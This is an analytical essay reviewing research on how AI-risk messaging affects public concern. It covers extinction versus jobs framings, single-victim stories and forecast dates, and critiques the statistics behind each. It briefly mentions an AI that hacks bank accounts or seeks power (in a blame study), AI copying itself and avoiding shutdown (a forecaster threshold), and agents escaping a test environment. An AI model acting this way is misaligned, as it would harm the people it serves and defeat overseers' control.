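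Still, the explanation is plausible. People who are unexpectedly asked for the chance of human extinction may give a high number without having thought of any objections. The lists then supplied up to three objections, with no replies, shortly before the second question. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested printing a response after each counterargument, to see whether the direction would flip again or only the effect of the argument would remain. Kestin also raised counterarguments at the Harvard book talk, but Soares was there to reply, and the two counted 29 people who moved up and 6 who moved down.

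If the first round is representative, experiments with one-sided texts overestimate an argument's effect in public debate, where opponents reply. The size of the overestimate is unknown, but the responses of a total of 28 people who changed their minds suggest that the effect can reverse direction.

### Boxes, sliders, buttons and odds

Grace and Young also varied how people entered their probabilities. Some typed a number into a text box, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%.

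People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace explains that it is hard to hit the same number twice if you don't remember it. So some people who seemed to change their minds may only have missed their previous position. More surprisingly, people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people with text boxes, even though moving from one button to the next requires a fairly large change of opinion.

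People also gave substantially lower estimates with the buttons before reading any argument. One button was for probabilities below 1% and another for 1 to 5%, and Young suspects that seeing these options made low answers feel more acceptable.

Converting the buttons into numbers can also exaggerate small changes of opinion. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends, so the 1–5% button counts as 2.2% and the 5–25% button as 11.2%. Someone who moves from the first button to the second adds 9 points to the total, even if their opinion only went from just under 5% to just over it.

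The Forecasting Research Institute found that the question itself had a much larger effect. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the finding in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the Institute asked members of the public for the probability that various causes would wipe out humanity by 2100, the median answer was 2% for AI and 5% for all causes together.

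The Institute then asked the same people again, using a form that gave examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss at 1 in 2, death by lightning at 1 in 300,000 and a newborn's chance of becoming US president at 1 in 10 million. Participants had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%. For extinction from any cause, it was 1 in 15 million.

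A list of examples can't have changed anyone's opinion about AI that much. Many people probably hold a vague view such as "very unlikely" and look for a number to match it. A 2% chance looks very small on a percentage scale but enormous next to the odds of being killed by lightning or becoming president. When the Institute removed the rarest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list.

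In conversation, people can express optimism about AI and still give a substantial chance of extinction. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI but, when pressed for the chance of extinction, suggested about 15%.

The examples pulled people toward tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them toward whole numbers between 1 and 99, so the odds of 1 in 30 million should not be read as what the public really believes. Odds can also be misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take a 1 in 700 chance to be greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. Some participants who were asked to fill in X could have made the same mistake. The same work recommends giving a risk in several formats, and notes that for risks below 1%, frequencies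 such as "3 in every 10,000" may be easier to use than percentages with decimals.

The Institute's second form also changed both the examples and the format, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to one of four versions, which would use either percentages or odds, with either common or rare events as examples.

Comparisons between groups remain valid as long as everyone answers in the same format, but the size of an effect in percentage points may be a poor measure of how much opinions changed. If an argument raises a person's estimate of the risk a thousandfold, from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 30,000 (about 0.003%), a percentage slider would record no change.

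The wording of a question can also suggest how a catastrophe would happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked each participant one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version asked about "future AI advances" in general, and another about human inability to control advanced AI. In the 2022 edition of the survey, the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about losing control. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Naming a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine. The gap may also come from rounding, since different people answered each version and many choose either 5% or 10%, so a small difference between the groups could double the median.

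### Readers who know the subject

A good argument might have more effect on technical readers, who should be better able to follow its steps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, and about one in ten responded.

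They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, for instance that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Each then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why advanced AI may not do what people want
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that deals mainly with other technologies
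- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which doesn't mention extinction and served as the baseline.

After reading, participants were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field could not distinguish these shifts from chance and found no clear difference between the four texts.

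The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 participants remained after the reading, about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (again an assumption), the average changes for two texts would have to differ by nearly half a point to be distinguishable from chance. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines had an effect of about a quarter of a point, and this test would probably have missed an effect of that size.

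Russell's excerpt was rated the most plausible and convincing. That is weak evidence that it would persuade anyone, because such ratings only loosely matched changes of mind in the AI Impacts polls. The written comments are more informative about what puts experts off. One participant complained of dramatic storytelling without evidence, and two objected to forecasts that extrapolate a trend.

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to consider the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). But they may have read about AI safety because they were already worried, and the sample included safety researchers,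 who know the terms from their work. The randomly assigned texts produced no clear change in belief, though a five-minute excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing the field.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of longer exposure to the arguments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid specialists in catastrophic risks and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to engage with the arguments together. It offered cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

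Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, over a period of months, AI specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger was unsure whether persuasion or news during that time had lowered the specialists' estimate. The superforecasters did not become more worried after months of exposure to the case for AI risk.

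In a follow-up project, 22 people who disagreed even more strongly spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they barely converged. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end. The two groups were surprisingly close, at 40% and 30%, when asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the human population falling by at least half. The sceptics apparently accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe but mainly expected it to take much longer, so another account of how it might happen would not have addressed the disagreement.

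The sceptics said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They thought there was about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

### Misuse, takeover and who gets the blame

No large experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to stories of misuse, accident, takeover or gradual loss of control and then measured their concern. Surveys have asked about similar scenarios. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts on how likely and how serious they considered 18 scenarios, including misuse, accidents and existential risks. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that builds tools for better reasoning, distinguished 16 concerns in a study it ran in October 2025, including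 scams, concentrated power, superintelligence and the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Such ratings can show what people already fear, but they may not predict which scenarios would change risk estimates most, because a scenario people have never considered may raise their estimates more than one most of them already find likely.

One experiment varied how an AI came to cause harm, but it measured blame rather than concern. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only asks the system to make money, and it chooses to hack. In the last, the system decides for itself to seek power and steals the money to get it.

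Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the crime, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI had chosen the method, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They were almost the same in the power-seeking version, at 49 and 73, so it made little difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal.

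A campaigner's choice between a story of misuse and one of lost control may therefore also affect whom the audience holds responsible. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the theft, even though the developer was the furthest removed from it. As a result, they assigned less responsibility to the user, but no less to the AI.

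## Do stories about jobs, children or single victims work better than extinction?

When Americans have to choose between short messages about AI, they prefer those about jobs and children and put extinction last. Campaigners have probably made too much of that result, because nobody asked participants whether any message had made them more worried. A separate experiment found that stories about one victim raise concern more than statistics about many. Its most compelling story was about a chemical weapon, so campaigners may be able to make AI risk concrete without changing the subject to jobs.

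### Eighteen messages on six themes

The ranking comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues gave 1,063 Americans the MaxDiff exercise outlined earlier. They recruited through five survey panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They kept the 18 messages similar in length but varied the tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a very short story.

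Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk had the lowest average.

The weapons result doesn't fit the usual summary that people respond to everyday harms and not to catastrophe. A weapon that kills millions is one of the main disasters AI safety campaigners fear, and this theme did better than two others much closer to daily life. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security helped.

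Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics". Messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and messages about weapons mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about children did well even among people without children.

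One badly received message could also lower a theme's average considerably. People strongly disliked a mental health message that described AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the mental health theme would have scored about zero.

### How choices become scores

The simplest MaxDiff score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it:

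score = (best − worst) / shown

Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times, because 1,063 people each saw 15 rounds of four messages. As an invented example, a message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,200 − 700) / 3,540, or +0.14. A message would score zero if nobody picked it either way, or if people picked it as best and worst equally often.

Each round produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must balance around zero. Some messages will score below zero however persuasive the whole set is.

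Survey firms often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but the same limit applies. In a standard version, each message has a strength u, and the chance that someone picks message 1 as the best of four is:

P = e^u₁ / (e^u₁ + e^u₂ + e^u₃ + e^u₄)

Adding the same amount to all four strengths multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probability doesn't change. People's choices could therefore be the same whether all 18 messages change minds or none do.

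Suppose a message about jobs raised worry by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, one about children by 0.35 and one about extinction by 0.25. If people's choices between the messages matched these effects, the extinction message would rank last, even though its effect would be about as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found for extinction headlines.

Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a survey experiment with a control group to show that extinction messages persuade people less. They wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the test had the chance to do either. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

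Another weakness is that only three messages represent everything a campaigner could say about extinction. Other writers could have produced better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs. Each message appeared about 3,540 times, so the standard error from sampling people is only about 0.01. But if messages on the same theme typically differ by 0.10 (an assumption), the error in a theme's average is 0.10 / √3, or about 0.06.

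Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They wrote the messages hoping that public anger about jobs and children would lead to laws that also protect against catastrophe, such as mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability rules. They acknowledge that such campaigns might achieve only age limits for chatbots. The respondents' choices are still genuine, but the people who wrote the extinction messages already doubted that such messages work.

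### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality cause anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans wrote about either their own death or a neutral topic, then judged two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the writer who praised the country.

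Many Labs 4, a joint project of 17 laboratories, could not replicate this finding. Thinking about death made no detectable difference among the roughly 1,550 participants in its final analysis, even in laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory objected that an early version of the analysis included laboratories with fewer participants than the preregistered plan required, and argued that the effect appeared when those laboratories were excluded. The published version still found no effect. One failed replication doesn't refute a theory supported by hundreds of studies, but it makes the theory a poor basis for confident advice about AI.

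The theory also fits the Seismic results badly. In focus groups, people who talked about AI and children repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after extensive conversations with chatbots. If reminders of death made people turn away, the children theme should have done poorly too, but it came second.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider a similar objection, that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though it showed death on an enormous scale. They answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and so had a personal connection to destroyed cities. That may explain why the film didn't seem abstract, but having lived through bombing would hardly have made viewers think less about death.

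Experiments on AI messages don't show people turning away from messages about extinction either. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. People may still avoid such messages in everyday life, where they can scroll past a headline that a paid participant has to read. A better test would offer people a choice of articles and count how many open the one about extinction.

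Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence of what people search for when nobody pays them. Worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped after the death of a man in Belgium in 2023 and after news coverage of Setzer in 2024 and Raine in 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed far lower. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about Raine. This suggests a single death can draw attention to regulation. But people also search for whatever is in the news, so the comparison can't separate the appeal of the story from the amount of coverage.

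### One victim or many

For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment that tested the single-victim idea more directly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes how Ward and colleagues wrote stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the size of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep length and tone consistent.

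The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose after every kind of story, but significantly more after stories about individuals. The general rise might partly come from asking the same question twice, but that can't explain the difference between the versions.

The text of the post doesn't include the size of that difference. If about 900 people read each version, a standardised effect of roughly 0.1 would be statistically significant, and the measurement taken before reading would make even smaller effects detectable. So a difference described as "significantly more" could be barely noticeable to a campaigner.

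The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Unlike the others, which drew on news reports, it was fictional and set in the future. This matters for the argument about extinction because the Seismic test compared subjects, while Ward's compared ways of telling a story. These are separate choices, since a message about catastrophe can include a named victim and one about jobs can consist entirely of statistics.

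Unlike the others, the stories about individuals focused on a single person and made that person identifiable. Psychologists treat these as separate influences. Testing a story about ten named people, or one about a single anonymous person, would help to distinguish them.

Ward and colleagues expected individual victims to have more effect because of earlier research on charity. In a 2007 study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave about twice as much after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the comparison with about 1,000 people and found almost no difference. They also reanalysed earlier studies and found signs of publication bias, meaning that positive results had been more likely to be published.

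Maier, Wong and Feldman cautioned that their participants only said what they would donate, while those in the original study gave real money. Stories about single victims could also raise concern about AI even if they don't raise donations. Still, Ward's result is harder to accept from one experiment because the effect behind it isn't well established, so it needs a direct replication.

### Is vividness the cause?

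Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and the post concludes that vividness explains their greater effect. (One of its captions says the opposite, that these stories seemed less vivid, which is presumably a mistake.) The evidence is a mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of a message into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't:

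total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is how much more vivid readers found the single-victim version, and b is how much more concern people reported for each extra point of vividness, comparing readers of the same version. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, the effect through vividness is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points. If the direct effect is 0.02 points, the total is 0.17, and vividness appears to account for nearly all of it.

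In Ward's data, the direct effect was close to zero (b = −0.02, p = 0.422) after the team adjusted for vividness and how much control people felt they had. This is what "fully mediated" means in the post.

The weak point is b, because the researchers decided which version people read but not how vivid anyone found it. Someone who is easily moved, or who was already becoming worried, may rate a story as more vivid and also report more concern, which would make b positive even if vividness had no effect. In the invented example, if only half of the 0.3 reflects a real influence of vividness, then vividness contributes 0.075 points and the other 0.095 must come from something else, perhaps sympathy for the victim. The mediation analysis would look the same whether all of the 0.3 or only half of it reflected a real influence.

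To test vividness, researchers need to vary it separately from whether a story is about an individual or statistics. They could write a plain and a vivid version of each kind of story and randomly assign people to the four versions.

Clearer Thinking came closer to such a test in October 2025. It randomly gave 200 Americans one-sentence definitions of 16 dangers and gave another 203 the same definitions followed by longer descriptions with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer text on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not a statistically significant difference. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. concludes that making risks more vivid did not reliably increase concern.

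That is accurate, but the report's further claim that the extra information "made no difference" is too strong. A quarter of participants averaged 2 or less and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.93. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.09, and the 95% range runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.32, which includes an effect as large as that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. The longer descriptions also mostly explained how each danger works and featured few individual victims, so they tested detail more than vividness.

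### Which concerns weigh most?

Jobs came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth in Clearer Thinking's ratings, an order one would expect from the Seismic ranking. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Relationships with AI came fifteenth, even though Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% of people in their five-country survey worried about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% who worried about jobs. The wording may explain the difference, since Clearer Thinking described adults who fall in love with chatbots. Its list had no item specifically about children.

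People who rated each danger separately didn't dismiss the ones near the bottom, which a forced ranking can't show. Superintelligence averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other danger except the suffering of AI systems. People who worried more about one danger also tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a forced ranking can't show that either.

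The same survey fits poorly with the idea that people respond mainly to what affects them personally. Only 35% reported high concern about AI's effects on their own lives, compared with 55% for its effects on society. Among respondents, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* found a similar gap in March 2026. Some 79% of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, but 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to it within a year. When asked about losing a job in the next year for any reason, 52% were concerned. One would expect at least as much concern about this broader risk, since it includes losing a job to AI. Naming a cause may have made the loss easier to imagine, as it may have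 done when AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction. The four-point difference also suggests that much of the concern about losing jobs to AI is a general concern about losing work.

Blue Rose asked whether AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful, and 69% chose harmful, against 17% for beneficial. Many people evidently expect superintelligence to be mostly harmful without ranking it high among their worries. Blue Rose didn't ask respondents to weigh jobs against extinction.

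The firm also analysed survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its example warns that AI could eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. But the experiments measured support for a party rather than concern about AI, and viewers may have liked the promises more than they feared the threat.

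### A randomised comparison of harms

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of jobs and extinction messages, a preregistered trial in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, reports that the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the Lab's index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

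This trial is better evidence against extinction messages than the Seismic ranking, because different people read about different harms and nobody had to choose between them. But its scores are hard to interpret. The top harm scored exactly 100, so the scores were probably rescaled. If so, extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that its effect was a seventh of the largest possible one. If all the harms had produced similar results, rescaling would have made small gaps look large. The trial also measured willingness to act rather than concern, so it doesn't contradict the finding that extinction headlines raise concern.

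The table sets the trial beside the two surveys in which people compared or rated the subjects themselves.

| Study | What people did | Jobs | Children or relationships | Extinction or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Picked the best and worst messages | 1st of 6 themes | 2nd (children) | 6th (existential risk) |
| Travis M. | Rated their concern from 0 to 4 | 4th of 16 dangers | 15th (relationships with AI) | 13th (superintelligence) |
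| Social Change Lab, as reported in the post | Read about one harm, then reported willingness to act | 58 out of 100 | 38 (relationships) | 14 (extinction) |

Jobs beat extinction in all three comparisons, with different methods and in two countries, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of MaxDiff. It is less certain that jobs beat every other theme, because any ranking depends on which themes researchers include. Environmental damage easily won the British trial, but it wasn't among Seismic's six themes or on Clearer Thinking's list.

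The post argues that campaigners should save extinction for people who are already engaged, and it supports this with real-world events. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a march. The town's residents also had a specific building to oppose and a realistic chance of winning. A fairer comparison would use a petition against extinction risk, preferably one with an equally achievable demand.

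The post also says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The figures probably come from differently worded questions. If so, the apparent drop is weak evidence on whether extinction messages backfire.

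In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal apparently for the same project, Social Change Lab's director planned to compare harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately. The director didn't favour any harm in advance, which is reassuring, and acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise anyone outside it.

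Campaigners can combine several subjects. Engagious ran dial tests with conservative and liberal focus groups in the summer of 2026 and found that one sequence worked with men and women on both sides. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to a recent case of AI agents escaping a test environment, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups can't show whether the opening made people more receptive to the ending or whether they would have reacted the same way without it. Researchers could test this by giving the same passages to two large groups in opposite orders.

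## Does saying that powerful AI is close raise concern?

Warning that a danger from AI is close may not make people more worried about it. In an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, Americans who read that AI threatened jobs within two years were not detectably more worried than those who read that it would take 36 years. This is surprising because most people care more about the near future than the distant future. The experiment was about jobs, so it applies to extinction messages only by analogy.

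### One warning, three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and published the results in The Journal of Politics as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned people to read one of three short texts or to a control group that received no timeline. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival date of this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text.

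Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies. According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly changed. Together, the three texts modestly raised concern about unemployment caused by technology, but they didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

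Shorter timelines generally had no more effect than longer ones. The text about 2060 was the only one that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. UC Merced also says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result or with the paper's abstract. The safer conclusion is that receiving any forecast raised worry a little.

The 2060 result is odd, because anyone over 30 in March 2024 would be at least 66 by then and probably close to retirement. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. Chance is a simpler explanation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations relative to the control group, the 2026 text by 0.09 and the 2030 text by 0.08. If each group had 610 people, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be:

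standard error of d ≈ √(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057

A difference is statistically significant if it exceeds about twice its standard error, or 0.11, so only the 2060 text's effect would be significant. Pooling the three texts gives 1,830 readers and lowers the threshold to about 0.09, so the average effect of 0.10 would also be significant. These invented figures reproduce the published pattern, even though the effects of the 2060 and 2026 texts differ by only 0.04, far too little to tell them apart.

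By the same calculation, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16 between two dates. It is therefore good evidence that near dates don't have a large advantage, but only weak evidence against a small one.

Earlier work gives some support to the finding of no effect on policy views. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. This didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalisation. Menon and Zhang also cite wider research finding that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

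### Does a nearer event feel more concrete?

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, in which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant. Guests think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it they think about what to wear and how to get there. The theory covers distance in time and space, social distance (how different another person is from oneself) and likelihood, with improbable events counting as distant.

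People who expect AI to transform work in 2060 might therefore picture a vague trend, while those who expect it in 2026 might think about their own employer and rent. A near date raises worry in this way only if it makes the event more concrete and that concreteness makes the event more worrying.

Even in theory, it isn't clear whether saying that powerful AI is close should raise concern. A forecast for 2026 makes the event seem closer in time, but a reader who finds the forecast far-fetched will also think the event less likely, which makes it seem more distant.

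The link between time and concreteness has replicated poorly. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) report the Construal Level International Multilab Replication, in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, they repeated a 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope that had only 32 participants. People imagined doing 19 ordinary activities either tomorrow or next year and chose a concrete or an abstract description of each, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door.

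The effects in the table are values of d. A positive value means that people chose more abstract descriptions when the event was more distant, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | What the researchers varied | Participants | Original effect | Effect in the replication (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new apartment close by or in a distant city | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
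| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to the participant | 2,926 | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance that a friend will move | 2,936 | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but less than a tenth of its original size. People who imagined next year picked 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, compared with 9.09 for tomorrow. The reversed effect of social distance probably came from a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tended to sound more positive, and participants seem to have preferred positive descriptions for people like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the social effect disappeared and the effect of time rose to 0.12.

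Defenders of the theory blame the replication's methods. The commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* points to participants who were inattentive or answered in a second language, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of creating distance. It also reports an effect of time in both a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the design and measurement, but treats the results as a reason to revise how psychologists evaluate theories rather than declaring this one a success or failure.

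Inattention was common in the time experiment, where 21.5% of participants later failed to identify which date they had been asked to imagine. But excluding them didn't change the estimate of 0.08. The manipulation doesn't look weak either, since other participants rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98). Questionnaire scores had also changed substantially in an earlier test, when researchers directly asked people to think in abstract or concrete terms.

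More than one project has found this problem. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 published studies with 6,513 people in total, and 19 failed to replicate. The original studies in this field were usually small. Calderon and colleagues found a median of 70 participants in the experiments they examined, and calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 would take almost 5,000.

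None of these replications measured worry, but they change how much a date in a message about AI should be expected to raise it. If each standard deviation of extra concreteness raises worry by 0.3 standard deviations (an invented and fairly generous figure), the original effect of time implies that a near date would raise worry by 0.92 × 0.3 ≈ 0.28, which Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected. The replicated effect implies a rise of 0.08 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02, which would take about 27,000 people per group to detect. The gap between 2026 and 2060 is much wider than the gap between tomorrow and next year, so its effect could be larger. Still, construal level theory now gives little reason to be surprised that the date hardly mattered.

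### Readers who don't believe the date

People who think they have two years left to prepare have more cause for alarm than people who think they have 36, which is a more ordinary reason to expect a near date to raise worry. But the date can only have this effect on people who believe it, and participants' own estimates suggest that most of them didn't.

If so, the experiment shows that a short text can't convince people that automation is imminent, but not whether people who were convinced would worry more. If they would, campaigners need a more persuasive forecast. Otherwise, they should stop emphasising dates. UC Merced lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the things the design didn't test. A follow-up could ask readers how believable they find the date and vary who makes the forecast.

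Some readers may have missed the date. Calderon and colleagues included the time in all 19 activities, and a fifth of their participants still got it wrong afterwards. A year in a short text about jobs is probably easier to miss. But if a fifth of readers missed it and the rest responded normally, the effect would shrink by only a fifth, so missing the date can't explain much.

### A public that already expects advanced AI soon

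Another possibility is that the 2026 forecast was nothing new to people. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* describes a nationally representative US survey from 2023 in which the median guess was two years until AI had "general intelligence" and five years each until human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the same research, reports that these expected times had been getting shorter.

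Many Americans expected powerful AI soon even before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a pilot survey in which Americans gave a median probability of 44% that such AI would exist by 2027 and 62% that it would by 2037. AI experts expected it later.

These surveys could explain why the 2026 text had little effect, but they make the 2060 result harder to explain. The 2060 text significantly raised worry. If dates affected worry, it should have reassured anyone who expected general intelligence by about 2025, because it said transformative AI would arrive 35 years later than that.

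The survey answers also probably don't describe firm expectations. Researchers often use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing, yet the public expected them to arrive three years apart. In the same 2023 survey, 20% of respondents thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Many respondents may have been thinking of something like a better chatbot.

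The public can expect slower progress than experts do when a question describes a specific ability. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

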